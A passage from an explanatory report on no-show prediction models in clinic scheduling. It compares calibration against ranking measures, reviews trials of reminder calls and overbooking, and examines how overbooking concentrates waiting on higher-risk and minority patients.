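To compare schedules, Samorani and Harris drew ten appointments at random from the test data, built a timetable from each model's predictions, and then looked up who had really come. They did this 500 times, using the same draws for both models. Because the program slows down sharply as the number of distinct risks grows, they divided each set of ten patients into at most five risk groups. The table shows the average cost:

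| Risk groups | AdaBoost, 11.69% | Logistic, 11.69% | Saving | AdaBoost, 30% | Logistic, 30% | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.12 | 3.11 | 0.3% | 6.44 | 6.20 | 3.7% |
| 2 | 2.53 | 2.31 | 8.7% | 6.08 | 5.59 | 8.1% |
| 3 | 2.44 | 2.24 | 8.2% | 6.12 | 5.15 | 15.9% |
| 4 | 2.46 | 2.25 | 8.5% | 5.91 | 5.06 | 14.4% |
| 5 | 2.39 | 2.26 | 5.4% | 5.94 | 5.05 | 15.0% |

With a single group, the program uses only the average risk of the ten patients. Both models' estimates of that average were about right, and their schedules' costs did not differ significantly. With two or more groups, logistic regression's schedules were 5 to 9% cheaper on the first dataset and 8 to 16% cheaper on the second. A clinic choosing by AUC would have picked the model with the more expensive schedules.

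In practice, patients ask for appointments one at a time, so the researchers also tested a method that places each new request as close as possible to a similar patient's slot in one of the 500 timetables. Over 200 simulated sessions, schedules based on logistic regression cost 8.5% less on the first dataset and 9.7% less on the second.

Samorani and Harris conclude that a small improvement in the Brier score can bring a large saving. The improvement looks small because most of a Brier score comes from the base rate. On the second dataset, logistic regression's Brier score was only 0.025 lower than AdaBoost's, but its skill score was 16%, compared with 4% for AdaBoost. Logistic regression therefore improved on a constant prediction by about four times as much as AdaBoost did, which makes its much cheaper schedules less surprising.

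### Was the algorithm at fault?

The results could mean that AdaBoost is a poor choice for scheduling, or only that its probabilities needed correcting. On the second dataset, the probabilities seem to be the problem, because AdaBoost ranked patients slightly better than logistic regression did but gave every patient a predicted risk between 26% and 38%.

AdaBoost's Brier score shows that its range of predictions, 26% to 38%, was too narrow. If a model is calibrated, its Brier score equals the baseline minus the variance of its predictions. The baseline here is 0.21. Predictions in that range with an average of 30% can have a variance of at most about 0.0035, so a calibrated model that made them could score no lower than about 0.2065. AdaBoost scored 0.2014, so the real differences between its high-risk and low-risk patients must have been larger than it predicted.

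Better recalibration could have lowered AdaBoost's Brier score to about 0.175, level with logistic regression's 0.176. This estimate assumes a misprint in the variance that Samorani and Harris report for AdaBoost's predictions. The printed value, 0.0060, is impossible given the range of the predictions, whereas 0.0006 would fit the paper's other figures. If 0.0006 is right, the predictions needed to be about 7.7 times as far from their average. Platt scaling should have made this kind of correction, but it evidently did not on the second dataset. A calibration curve would have revealed the problem before anyone built a schedule.

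The case is less clear for the first dataset. AdaBoost's predictions ranged from 5% to 89%, and by the same arithmetic they were too spread out. Pulling them closer to the average would have lowered the Brier score only from 0.1001 to about 0.098, still well above logistic regression's 0.0932. A more flexible correction, such as isotonic regression, might have lowered the score further.

The results for the other models also suggest that AdaBoost was the main reason AUC and the Brier score ranked the models differently. Without it, the two measures rank the remaining five models in the same order on the first dataset. On the second, the rankings differ only in the order of naive Bayes and random forest, whose Brier scores are 0.0004 apart. AdaBoost had the best AUC on both datasets, but its Brier score was close to that of the decision tree, whose AUC on the first dataset was only 0.53.

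The experiment is therefore good evidence that wrong probabilities lead to worse schedules, but weak evidence for choosing logistic regression over AdaBoost. It covered schedules from only two models, and both datasets came from the same clinic. A manager who looked only at the Brier score would have discarded AdaBoost, but its AUC showed that its ranking was good, so the manager could have tried to repair its probabilities first.

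Harris and Samorani (2021), in *On selecting a probabilistic classifier for appointment no-show prediction*, report that choosing a model by log loss or Brier score instead of AUC improved schedules by 3 to 7%. They advise clinics not to use AUC to judge no-show predictions. That goes too far for a clinic that only wants to know whom to telephone first, since it needs a good ranking, which AUC measures. For building schedules, the advice fits their results, although a clinic can also recalibrate the model with the best AUC and compare the Brier scores again.

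### Choosing a model by its schedule cost

A clinic that wants cheap schedules could skip these measures and choose the model whose schedules cost least. The advantage is that cost weights each error by the harm it does, even when general measures would treat the errors alike. For example, confusing no-show risks of 5% and 10% may leave the schedule unchanged, while confusing 55% and 65% may change whether a patient shares a slot.

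One drawback is noise. When the example clinic books 23 patients with a 15% risk for 20 places, the cost per session has a mean of 158 and a standard deviation of about 127. The average over 50 sessions therefore has a standard error of 18, or 11% of the mean, which is as large as many of the differences between AdaBoost and logistic regression. Replaying the same sessions with both models, as Samorani and Harris did, removes some of this noise, because a session with unusually many absences affects both.

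Chance differences between test sessions can noticeably change the measured cost. On the second dataset, logistic regression's schedules cost 5.05 when the program placed all ten patients at once, but 4.64 when it placed them one by one. Placing them one by one should not cost less, because the program doesn't know who will ask next. The most likely explanation is that the 200 sessions in the second test happened to be easier than the 500 in the first.

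Some tests are much smaller than that. *Reducing endoscopic procedure backlog by improving efficiency* compares scheduling methods over eight days in two procedure rooms. Standard 30-minute appointments fitted in 203 patients, with 13 minutes of overtime per room per day. One alternative fitted in 204, with 15 minutes of overtime. One or two unusually long procedures could explain a difference that small.

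Another drawback of schedule cost is that it depends on a clinic's own costs and working methods. In the eight-patient sessions, Samorani and Harris set the cost of an overtime slot at three or ten times that of a patient's wait. For one mix of patients, with six slots and an average risk of 25%, ignoring individual risks raised the schedule cost by 30% at the lower overtime cost and 14% at the higher one. Two clinics with the same patients and the same model could thus value the model differently, even though its Brier score would be the same at both.

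Which costs a study includes can matter as much as the prices it assigns to them. Alawadhi, Jenkins and colleagues (2025), in *Development and evaluation of prediction models to improve the hospital appointments overbooking*, used a simpler measure, the gap between the number of appointments available and the number of patients who attended. Patients missed 21.3% of the 947,364 appointments in their data, which came from the Royal Hospital in Muscat, Oman. The models' AUC ranged from 0.738 in paediatrics to 0.845 in oncology.

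The researchers simulated each clinic's day 1,000 times. They compared overbooking by a fixed percentage, from 5% to 40%, with overbooking by the number of no-shows the model predicted for that day's patients. The draft they submitted for peer review reports that the models did better than fixed overbooking. Even so, the largest share of appointments left unused under the clinic-specific models ranged from 10.4% in oncology to 25.0% in gastroenterology.

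Part of that advantage may come from knowing each clinic's base rate. Patients missed 13.8% of oncology appointments and 28.3% of urology appointments. If the extra patients are as likely to miss their appointments as the others, oncology needs about 16% overbooking to fill every place on average, and urology needs about 39%. No single percentage suits both clinics, but a manager could calculate each clinic's figure from past attendance without a model. A fair test of the individual predictions would compare them with the best fixed percentage for the same clinic.

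The gap between places and patients also doesn't measure waiting. A day with 20 places and 20 patients who attend counts as perfect even if five of them arrive at once. Alawadhi and colleagues assembled each simulated day from a random sample of appointments, which broke up any absences that had a common cause, such as a storm or a strike. Samorani and Harris did the same when they drew their ten patients. Real days therefore probably vary more than the simulated ones.

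### How good would a model have to be?

A clinic may want to know what a model would save before it pays anyone to build one. Smet (2025), in *Simulating Classification Models for Ex-Ante Evaluation of Predict-Then-Optimize Methods*, describes how to estimate this with artificial predictions. The analyst takes past cases with known outcomes and chooses a recall and a false positive rate. Each real no-show then gets a flag with a probability equal to the recall, and each attender gets one with a probability equal to the false positive rate. The analyst builds a schedule from these flags and calculates its regret:

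regret = cost of the schedule built from the predictions − cost of the schedule built from the true outcomes

Repeating this for many combinations of recall and false positive rate shows which ones keep the regret acceptably low.

Suppose the example clinic books 20 regular patients and adds one extra patient, who always comes, for each patient the model flags. A perfect model would leave no empty places and no surplus patients, so the whole cost of a session is regret. With Model B's recall of 60% and false positive rate of 12.9%, the average cost is about 228 per session, compared with 300 without overbooking. But adding two extra patients to every session, without a model, costs only 154. At the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 7.7% for adding one patient per flag to match this rule.

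The calculation evaluates only Model B's flags, not its probabilities. It also draws each flag independently, so every no-show is equally likely to be missed. A real model tends to miss the same kinds of patients, and if the clinic books those patients together, the errors will cluster in certain sessions.

Solving the scheduling problem thousands of times can be slow, so Smet also tried a shortcut that measures the regret from each error separately and adds the results. At the example clinic, a false flag on its own costs 150 and a missed no-show costs 100. An average session has 2.2 false flags and 1.2 missed no-shows, so the shortcut gives 450, about twice the true figure. It overestimates here because a false flag and a missed no-show in the same session cancel out.

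Smet found the same contrast in three standard problems, none of them about no-shows. For ordering jobs on a machine, the shortcut's estimate of regret was usually within 0.5%, because the effects of the errors mostly added up. For finding the quickest route through a road network, it could overstate the regret by more than 100%, because several errors might lead to the same wrong turn.

The damage from an error also depends on what staff can do once they discover it. In *Prediction accuracy versus rescheduling flexibility in elective surgery management*, Smet, Doneda and colleagues (2025) examined this with predictions of how long surgical patients would stay in hospital. They ran simulations based on records from Belgium's largest university hospital and created the predictions by adding random errors to the true lengths of stay. When beds ran short, the simulated hospital could postpone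 admissions, admit patients to another ward, transfer patients already admitted, or do all three. The researchers counted cancelled operations, patients left on the waiting list, patients whose plans changed, and occupied beds.

More accurate predictions gave better results overall, but flexibility limited the damage from poor ones. Postponement alone led to the most cancellations, and combining all three responses led to the fewest. When predictions were right on average, making them more precise hardly improved bed occupancy until the standard deviation of the errors fell below three days. A hospital could therefore pay for a model that reduced the standard deviation from five days to four and see almost no change in bed occupancy.

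When predicted stays were too short, the hospital admitted more people and shortened the waiting list, but cancelled more operations. When predicted stays were too long, it cancelled fewer operations, but the waiting list grew. The root-mean-square error can't show this difference because it ignores the direction of the errors.

The three-day figure concerns length of stay, so it has no direct equivalent for clinic no-shows, but the result still bears on how a clinic should test a model. Overbooking errors do less harm when a surplus patient can see another doctor who is free than when a doctor works alone. A simulation that leaves out such options will overstate the value of better predictions.

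### Training a model on the cost itself

Analysts can also train a model to minimise schedule cost, rather than only using that cost to compare finished models. Smet traces this approach to Elmachtoub and Grigas, who called it "Smart Predict-then-Optimize". Their method penalises the extra cost of the decision that a prediction leads to, while ordinary training penalises the distance between the prediction and the outcome.

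The cost is awkward to train on because it changes in jumps. If patients are double-booked above a predicted risk of 60%, raising a prediction from 50% to 59% doesn't change the decision, but raising it to 61% does. Most training methods improve a model through many small adjustments, most of which would have no effect on the cost. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore replaced the cost with a smoother substitute that is easier to minimise.

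Whether training on the decision beats ordinary training depends partly on how well the model can fit the data. Smet summarises a later theoretical result by Elmachtoub and colleagues, which found that predicting first and optimising afterwards gives lower regret if the model is flexible enough to represent the true relationship and has plenty of data. If the model is too simple, training on the decision can do better, because it uses the model's limited flexibility on the predictions that affect the decision most. A clinic with a basic model and one fixed use for it would gain the most from this approach.

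Smet cites work by Cameron and colleagues showing that when costs depend on combinations of related quantities, predicting each quantity separately can lead to bad decisions, even if every prediction is as good as possible. Clinic schedules can have this problem. A shared slot becomes crowded only if both patients come, and when bad weather affects both, their separate probabilities aren't enough to work out the chance that both come. A model trained on past schedule costs could learn how the patients' attendance is linked, but so could a model that predicts the number of absences directly.

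Training a model to minimize schedule cost has the same disadvantages as using schedule cost to choose between models. The costs are noisy, so the model needs more data to learn from them. The trained model also depends on the prices used in training. At a clinic with a 60% threshold, a model that gave 61% to everyone worth double-booking and 10% to everyone else would produce perfect decisions. If the loss from a crowded slot then fell from 150 to 100, the threshold would become 50%. The model couldn't identify the patients whose chance of not showing up was between 50% and 60%, so the clinic would have to retrain it. With calibrated probabilities, the scheduler would only need to change the threshold.

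In their double-booking study, Amalina and An trained the no-show model in the usual way and used trial-and-error learning only for the booking policy. They compared ten trained policies with single-booking and with fixed rules that double-booked above thresholds from 50% to 90%. Their main measure was utilisation, the share of slots that exactly one patient attended.

Nine of the ten policies scored between 76% and 79% on utilisation, compared with 64% for single-booking and 68% to 71% for the fixed rules. The tenth scored 63.5%. It had learned only to avoid slots where both patients came, which leaving a slot empty also does. The policy trained only on utilisation scored 78.3%, slightly below the 78.9% of one trained only to keep expected attendance close to one patient per slot. The difference is well within the variation between the five test runs, but it shows that training on a measure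 doesn't guarantee the best result on it.

These comparisons don't measure how much wrong probabilities add to a schedule's cost, because the simulation used the no-show model's own predictions to decide who came. If the model gave a patient a 70% risk, the simulated patient stayed away 70% of the time. Every prediction was therefore correct in the simulation, so even a badly calibrated model would have passed.

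Amalina and An tested how their combined score responded to slight changes in the predicted risks during testing. Changes of 3% generally moved the score by less than 1%. Changes of 5% did more harm, and overestimating absences was worse than underestimating them, as it was for the example clinic's booking totals. But errors in real clinics can be much larger, as Blalock and colleagues found with Epic's scores for endoscopy patients.

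## What has happened when clinics acted on the predictions?

In Amalina and An's simulation, patients missed appointments exactly as often as the model predicted. Real patients may miss more or fewer, and they may also behave differently after a clinic has phoned them or kept them waiting. A clinic can find out only by using the predictions and recording what happens.

### What each kind of study can show

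A simulation shows what would happen if its assumptions held. *Using overbooking to manage no-shows in an Italian healthcare center* reports both a simulation and a real test at an MRI unit in southern Italy. With one scanner and a no-show rate of 15%, overbooking raised simulated revenue per hour by 12.6%, close to the 15.4% that the unit recorded in practice. But simulated overtime rose by at most a minute and a half a day, compared with ten minutes in practice. The ten-minute figure is too uncertain to prove the simulation wrong, but the simulation had advantages over the real unit because its patients missed appointments with exactly the probabilities in the model and a new patient was always available for every extra slot.

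A before-and-after comparison uses real patients, but it can't separate the effect of the predictions from the effects of anything else that changed. Flagel describes two, neither with a control group. No-shows fell by 9% across 12 clinics of a US health system, and by 50.7% in a primary care network in the United Arab Emirates, where coordinators contacted high-risk patients. The calls alone are unlikely to explain the second figure. If the model identified 60% of no-shows, as Model B does, the coordinators would have had to prevent about 85% of those to halve the total. In the trials below, the largest reduction among patients selected for calls was about half.

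In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients or sessions get the new treatment, so a mild spring or a bus strike should affect both groups alike. Oikonomidi, Norman and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive model-based interventions to reduce outpatient no-shows*, left out studies without a control group from the same period because season, weather and holidays all help to predict no-shows. A clinic that introduces calls after a bad winter would probably see some improvement even if the calls had no effect.

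### Eight studies in one review

The review, whose last search was in July 2022, covers seven randomised trials and the Italian study, which was not randomised. All eight used a model to select the patients or the slots. The relative risk in the table is the no-show rate with the intervention divided by the rate without it, so 0.61 means the rate was 39% lower with the intervention.

| What the clinic did | Studies | Appointments | Relative risk of a no-show | Certainty of the evidence |
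|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephoned patients | 3 trials | 4,959 | 0.61 (median; range 0.49–0.75) | Moderate |
| Sent an extra text message | 1 trial | 158,669 | 0.91 (median; range 0.89–0.93) | High |
| Had a "navigator" call and help with obstacles | 1 trial | 4,425 | 0.55 | Moderate |
| Overbooked | 2 trials, 1 other | 31,766 | Not calculated | Very low |

The median relative risk of 0.61 comes from only two of the three call trials, with 4,959 appointments between them, because Oikonomidi and colleagues could not calculate a relative risk for the third. One of the two, in Spain, covered two departments, which probably supplied two of the three values behind the median. Its control patients got no reminder. In the other trial, control patients already received an automated call, and the relative risk was 0.75. A clinic that already sends reminders should expect a relative risk nearer to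 0.75.

The text trial compared two messages with one, so it doesn't show that texts are much less effective than calls. It does suggest that reminders can work even when the predicted probabilities are wrong. Patients qualified for the extra text if their predicted risk was above 51% in primary care or above 21% in mental health. If those predictions had been calibrated, these patients would have missed at least 45% of their appointments. The review reports a no-show rate of 11.4% without the extra text. If that figure covers the same patients, the predictions were about four times too high, and a scheduler who added them up would have overbooked far too much.

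### A trial of reminder calls

In *Targeted Reminder Phone Calls to Patients at High Risk of No-Show*, Shah, Cronin and colleagues (2016) tested reminder calls at a primary care clinic of Massachusetts General Hospital, where the average no-show rate was 7%. Over 24 weeks they screened 20,955 patients and enrolled the 2,247 whose predicted no-show risk was at least 15%. They assigned patients to groups by the last digit of their record number. Both groups got an automated call three days before the appointment. Patients in the intervention group were also due a call from a staff member a week before the appointment, with questions such as "What are you doing before your appointment?" to get them to plan the day.

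Among appointments that patients either kept or missed, the no-show rate was 22.8% with the calls and 29.2% without them, a difference of 6.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 9.8). This difference may understate the effect of a completed call, because 27% of the intervention group did not get a call before every appointment. However, anyone who can see a patient's record number can work out their group, and the review rated the trial's randomisation at high risk of bias.

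Counting all appointments, including those that patients cancelled or moved, shows where the avoided no-shows went:

| Per 100 appointments | With staff calls | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | 16.0 | 21.4 | −5.4 |
| Attended | 54.3 | 51.9 | +2.4 |
| Cancelled | 13.1 | 11.5 | +1.6 |
| Rescheduled | 14.2 | 12.2 | +2.0 |
| Other | 2.3 | 3.0 | −0.7 |

Fewer than half of the avoided no-shows became visits, and the rise in visits was not statistically significant. Most of the others were cancelled or rescheduled. Patients made these changes 1.9 days ahead on average, compared with 1.6 days without the calls, which leaves little time to offer the appointment to someone else. The amount of work that doctors billed per patient did not differ significantly either.

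Calls had a smaller effect in a randomised study by Tarabichi and colleagues (summarised by Flagel) at a US safety-net provider. Schedulers rang patients whose predicted no-show risk was at least 15%, and the no-show rate was 33%, compared with 36% under standard care.

None of this supports using the same predictions for overbooking. Shah's flags, like Model B's, are good enough for calls but not for double-booking, because 71% of the flagged patients in the control group who had not cancelled or rescheduled turned up. If the example clinic double-booked 1,000 slots held by such patients, with G = 100 and L = 150, it would gain 29,200 from filling slots that would have gone empty and lose 106,200 from slots where both patients came.

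The trial also didn't test whether the probabilities were right, since doubling every risk above 15% would have left the call list unchanged. It didn't test the choice of patients either, because staff called nobody with a predicted risk below 15%. If calls prevent the same share of no-shows in everyone, 100 calls to average patients at this clinic would prevent about 1.5 no-shows, compared with 6.4 for 100 calls to flagged patients. That makes targeting look worthwhile, but it assumes that calls work equally well in both groups.

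### Would reminding everyone work as well?

Oikonomidi and colleagues found no study that compared targeted with untargeted reminders directly, and Flagel still knew of none in October 2026.

The closest evidence comes from *Optimizing number and timing of appointment reminders*, a trial that gave 54,066 patients, whatever their risk, either one automated reminder or two:

| Share of appointments missed | Reminder 3 days before | Reminder 1 day before | Both |
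|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 5.8% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| High-risk patients | 25.0% | 24.2% | 20.5% |

The second reminder prevented about four missed visits per 100 high-risk patients and about one per 100 patients overall. Targeting high-risk patients therefore prevents more no-shows per message, but sending the second reminder to everyone prevents more in total, unless it makes low-risk patients less likely to come. An automated message costs almost nothing, so a clinic has little reason to ration it. It has more reason to ration staff calls, because each one takes time that could go to another patient.

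Better wording may also reduce no-shows more than better targeting. In 14 Israeli hospitals, Berliner Senderey and colleagues randomly assigned patients to a standard text or one of eight alternatives, without using a model. According to Flagel, the no-show rate was 14.2% with the best message and 21.1% with the standard one.

The University of Pennsylvania's *Automated calls added to SMS reminders reduce missed appointments* describes a compromise in which a no-show model chooses which patients get an automated call as well as the usual text. In a survey of 186 patients there who had missed appointments, the most common reason, given by 22%, was not knowing they had an appointment, which a reminder can address. To test whether the model helps, a trial of this kind would also need a group in which the same number of calls went to patients chosen at random.

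### Three tests of overbooking

The Italian unit used its model to create extra slots two days ahead. For each booked scan, the software multiplied the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the no-show probability by the scan's length. It added up the resulting minutes until they covered a whole scan, then opened an extra slot next to the booking with the highest no-show probability. If every scan takes 30 minutes and the lower end is always 13%, each booking contributes 3.9 minutes, so the software opens one extra slot for every eight bookings.

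Using the lower end of the confidence interval makes the method cautious, which suits a clinic where crowding does more harm than an empty place. But the amount of caution depends on the interval's width, not on the size of those harms. The interval narrows as the model gets more data, so after a few more years of records the same rule would overbook more, even if G and L had not changed.

The results, from the first half of 2015, are weak evidence for the model. The model ranked patients poorly, with an AUC of 0.65 on new data, and the researchers could not assign days to overbooking at random. If busy days were more likely to reach the total needed for an extra slot, the overbooked days would have earned more per hour even without it. The Italian unit also had five scanners. In the simulations, where patients could use any free scanner, overbooking added 6.7 minutes of waiting with one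 scanner and 2.7 minutes with five, so the unit's waiting times are unlikely to apply to a doctor working alone.

Cronin and Kimball (2014), in *Success of Automated Algorithmic Scheduling in an Outpatient Setting*, randomly assigned dermatology sessions at Massachusetts General Hospital to two methods of double-booking. In 257 sessions, schedulers followed a program's recommendations, which were based on a model with an AUC of 0.71 and on each doctor's preferences. In the other 262, they double-booked in their usual way. An average of 15.7 patients arrived per session with the program and 15.2 without it. After adjustment for the doctor, the difference was 0.42 patients per session.

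That result leaves out one doctor, for whom the researchers had set the program's limit on bookings too low. With this doctor included, the difference falls to 0.27 and is no longer statistically significant. The doctors didn't know which sessions used the program, and they said they were about equally busy in both groups. However, the researchers did not report how long patients waited.

Booking more people could also increase arrivals, even without any skill in choosing where to put them. One of the two doctors with the largest gains, 1.4 patients per session, had rarely double-booked before. A simple instruction to add one patient to each of that doctor's sessions might have achieved much the same. Cronin and Kimball think the gains varied between doctors because the program booked more aggressively than some were used to and less aggressively than others were.

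The remaining trial took place at an endoscopy clinic for US veterans. *Predictive overbooking and active recruitment increases uptake of endoscopy appointments* (May, Reid and colleagues, 2017) compares 17 randomly selected weeks of overbooking with 17 control weeks without it. In the overbooking weeks, staff offered patients an appointment within two weeks, in sessions where the model predicted a no-show, and warned them of longer waits and possible rescheduling. The program recruited 111 extra patients, and average use of capacity rose from 86% to 100%. Oikonomidi and colleagues report that the clinic also finished about half an hour later on overbooked days.

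This is good evidence that the program as a whole filled places but made days longer. It can't show how much the model contributed, because the control weeks had neither the model nor the recruitment. Staff might also have filled most of the empty places by offering the same number of early appointments in randomly chosen sessions.

None of the three studies compared two groups of sessions that got the same number of extra patients, with only one group using individual predictions to place them. That comparison is needed to settle the model's value. Flagel's search in the summer of 2026, which was not systematic, found no newer overbooking trial. At the example clinic, the cost of a session has a standard deviation of about 127, so a trial making this comparison would need roughly 630 sessions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a saving of 20 per session. Cronin and Kimball had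 about 260 in each group.

### Calls that prevent the predicted no-shows

A model's records become harder to interpret once staff act on its predictions. Suppose the example clinic rings all 200 patients whom Model B flags, and the calls work as well as the median in the review, with a relative risk of 0.61. The 90 no-shows among them fall to about 55:

| | Without calls | With calls |
|---|---|---|
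| No-shows per 1,000 bookings | 150 | 115 |
| Precision | 45% | 27.5% |
| Recall | 60% | 48% |
| AUC | 0.735 | 0.66 |
| Accuracy of Model B | 83% | 79.5% |
| Accuracy of "everyone will come" | 85% | 88.5% |

Every measure of the model gets worse because the calls succeeded. A manager who saw only these figures might replace the model. An analyst might retrain it on the new data, in which the flagged patients miss 27.5% of their appointments. If the clinic calls only patients with a predicted risk above 30%, it would stop calling these patients, and their no-show rate would return to 45%.

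Flagel describes the same problem in models that use missed appointments to predict a patient's health. The better the outreach works, the weaker the link between missed appointments and health appears in the data, and a model simply retrained on that data will predict as if attendance no longer mattered.

A clinic that both rings patients and overbooks therefore needs two probabilities for each patient. It uses the risk without a call, 45%, to decide whom to ring, and the risk after the call, 27.5%, to add up the expected absences for the session. In the example clinic, the calls reduce the average number of absences among 20 patients from three to 2.3, and the best number to book from 23 to 22. If the clinic kept booking 23, the expected cost would be about 164 per session instead of 136.

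Double-booking distorts the records less, because the patient who already holds the slot usually doesn't know about the second booking. Whether that patient comes is therefore still a fair test of the prediction. Double-booking may affect later attendance if people who have waited an hour are less willing to return. This is plausible but untested, since Oikonomidi and colleagues found that none of the eight studies measured patients' experience apart from their waiting time.

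Base rates also change for reasons unrelated to the model, as they did at the arthroplasty clinic. The no-show rate at the Italian centre fell from 14.85% to 13.8% after it introduced text reminders for all its services in April 2014.

### Epic's model at Mount Sinai

The largest record of a no-show model in daily use comes from Mount Sinai in New York, where Noori and colleagues logged 2.9 million predictions from the second version of Epic's model between May and December 2025. Epic had trained that version on appointments from 2014 to 2017. Schedulers see the score when they book an appointment and when they review the schedule, and each department decides whether to call the patient, overbook the slot or do nothing.

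The AUC was 0.646 on normal days, better than the 0.58 that Agovi and colleagues found for the first version in Texas, but still a weak ranking. The researchers also used the last prediction before each appointment, when the model had the most information. That prediction was made less than 24 hours ahead, which may be too late to fill an extra slot.

During heat waves, storms, floods and snow, the no-show rate rose by an average of 5.5 percentage points, or about one more absence in a session of 20, which made the expected total less accurate. The ranking of patients also got worse, with the AUC falling by as much as 0.084, to about 0.56.

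The probabilities were often wrong in ordinary conditions too. For appointments that staff had changed after the first booking, the predictions were 9.6 percentage points too high on average, so a scheduler who added them up would expect about two absences too many among 20 patients. For evening appointments, the predictions were too low. The model predicted that 31.7% of patients would miss their visit, and 58.5% did. Women's health appointments made up a far larger share of visits in the evening than during the rest of the day. Evening visits accounted for only 0.07% of the predictions, so this error would hardly change an overall average.

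At Mount Sinai, the predictions were about 10 percentage points too high whether or not staff had recorded a call, so successful calls can't be the main reason for the error. The no-show rate was 4.3 points lower among patients with a recorded call, but that difference doesn't measure the effect of the calls, because staff didn't choose whom to call at random.

### What to monitor, and whom to leave alone

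A clinic that overbooks should compare expected with actual absences every month, separately for each department, for morning and evening sessions, and for patients with and without a call. Small differences may be due to chance. With 1,000 bookings a month and a base rate of 15%, chance alone gives the monthly no-show rate a standard deviation of 1.1 points, and more when absences are correlated. A persistent gap of three or four points is worth correcting. The clinic should record days of severe weather separately, so that one snowstorm doesn't prompt a change to the model.

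The clinic should also track the calibration slope and the AUC, although calls distort both. It should count empty places and measure waiting time and overtime, because schedulers can use accurate predictions badly. It should also record cancelled and rescheduled appointments, because they accounted for much of the fall in no-shows in the Boston trial.

To find out what would have happened without the calls, the clinic can give a random tenth of the flagged patients only the ordinary reminder. With 10,000 bookings a year, Model B flags 2,000, so 200 would go without a staff call. If calls have a relative risk of 0.61, this would lead to about 35 extra no-shows a year. The clinic could then estimate the untreated no-show rate to within about seven percentage points, which is enough to distinguish 45% from 27.5%. The unflagged patients need no such group because staff don't call them.

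The choice of whom to call has to be random, and it should apply to a patient for the whole year, since a call about one appointment may affect the next. An analyst can then retrain the model on patients who got no call, or use everyone's data and include assignment to a call as an input. Flagel recommends the second approach, which relies on the random assignment. Without it, calls might appear to cause no-shows because staff ring the patients they are most worried about.

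To test overbooking, the clinic should set aside whole sessions for comparison instead of individual patients, because one surplus arrival delays everyone who comes later. It could choose weeks at random, as the veterans' clinic did, but use a fixed rule in the comparison weeks to add as many extra patients as in the prediction weeks. The difference in idle time, waiting and overtime would then show what the individual predictions contribute.

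## Who waits when the prediction is wrong?

A schedule's total waiting time doesn't show which patients waited. Overbooking by predicted risk tends to concentrate the waiting on patients whom the model rated as likely no-shows but who came anyway, because efficient schedules often put the people most likely to be absent into shared slots or the slots that follow.

If one group of patients has a higher no-show risk, its members get more of the overbooked slots. *Personal, health system, and geosocial disparities in appointment nonadherence*, a study of family medicine clinics in Pennsylvania, found that ethnic minority patients were 1.24 to 1.65 times as likely as White patients to miss an appointment, after adjustment for other factors. Patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, were 1.64 times as likely as those with commercial insurance. Black and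 Hispanic patients in the US already wait longer than White patients at doctors' offices on average, according to *Association of Simulated Patient Race/Ethnicity With Scheduling of Primary Care Appointments*, so this kind of overbooking could widen that gap.

### Five patients, four slots

Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI*, explain the mechanism with five patients, a to e, who share four half-hour slots. Their example has no figures for risk, so suppose that c, d and e belong to a group whose members miss 40% of their appointments, and that a and b belong to a group whose members miss 10%. The model gives each patient exactly the right risk, and absences are independent. If a slot of overtime costs nine times as much as one patient's wait of one slot, no timetable has a lower expected cost than this one:

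| Slot | Patient | No-show risk | Average wait if the patient comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | a | 10% | 0 minutes |
| 9:30 | d and e | 40% each | 9 minutes each |
| 10:00 | c | 40% | 10.8 minutes |
| 10:30 | b | 10% | 6.5 minutes |

When d comes, there is a 60% chance that e comes too. In half of those cases d is the one who waits 30 minutes, so d's average wait is 0.6 × 0.5 × 30, or 9 minutes. Patient c waits 30 minutes whenever d and e both come, which happens 36% of the time. Patient b waits only if c, d and e all come. Among patients who come, the higher-risk group waits 9.6 minutes on average and the lower-risk group 3.2.

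The model is perfectly calibrated for both groups, so better predictions can't close this gap. A different timetable can. In the table below, a wait of one slot costs 1 and a slot of overtime costs 9:

| Order of patients | Wait, higher-risk group | Wait, lower-risk group | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, then d and e, then c, then b | 9.6 minutes | 3.2 minutes | 2.52 |
| d and e, then c, then a, then b | 9.6 minutes | 6.2 minutes | 2.52 |
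| d and e, then a, then c, then b | 9.2 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 2.63 |

The second timetable costs the same as the first because the reduction in overtime offsets the extra waiting. The third costs 4% more and almost closes the gap between the groups. But it shortens the higher-risk group's average wait by only about 20 seconds, and most of the change comes from making the lower-risk group wait five minutes longer. A clinic that reported only the difference between the groups would count this as a large improvement, even though patients in the higher-risk group would hardly notice it.

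### Race and waiting at a specialty clinic

*Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2019) studied the problem using data from a large specialty clinic whose Black patients had a higher no-show probability than its other patients. Under a standard cost-minimising method, the Black patients in the data waited about 30% longer than the others. *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021), a press release from the study's publisher, INFORMS, says Black patients can wait 30% longer at doctors' offices and other healthcare facilities. The study supports that figure only for one clinic's data and one scheduling method.

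The standard method minimises a weighted sum of all patients' waiting time and the provider's idle time and overtime. Samorani and colleagues kept the predictions and changed the first part of the sum:

revised cost = cost of waiting in the racial group expected to wait longest + cost of idle time + cost of overtime

Reducing the wait of a group that already waits less no longer earns the program anything, so it looks for savings in the other group's wait. The researchers call this objective "race-aware" because the program has to know each patient's race. They also tried a race-unaware objective, which minimises the wait of the individual patients expected to wait longest. Shanklin and colleagues give the results of these and two other approaches, with schedule quality measured against the standard method:

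| Method | Extra waiting for Black patients | Loss of schedule quality |
|---|---|---|
| Standard objective | about 30% | – |
| Same risk for everyone | none | 14% |
| No socio-economic predictors | 10% | 4% |
| Race-unaware objective | 8% | 4% |
| Race-aware objective | not statistically significant | 1% |

A loss of only 1% is less surprising after the five-patient example, where timetables with very different gaps cost the same or nearly the same. The standard program picks the cheapest timetable even if the next one costs hardly more and treats the two groups much more alike. The size of the loss at other clinics depends on how many such near-ties their patients and prices allow, which we can't tell from one clinic's data.

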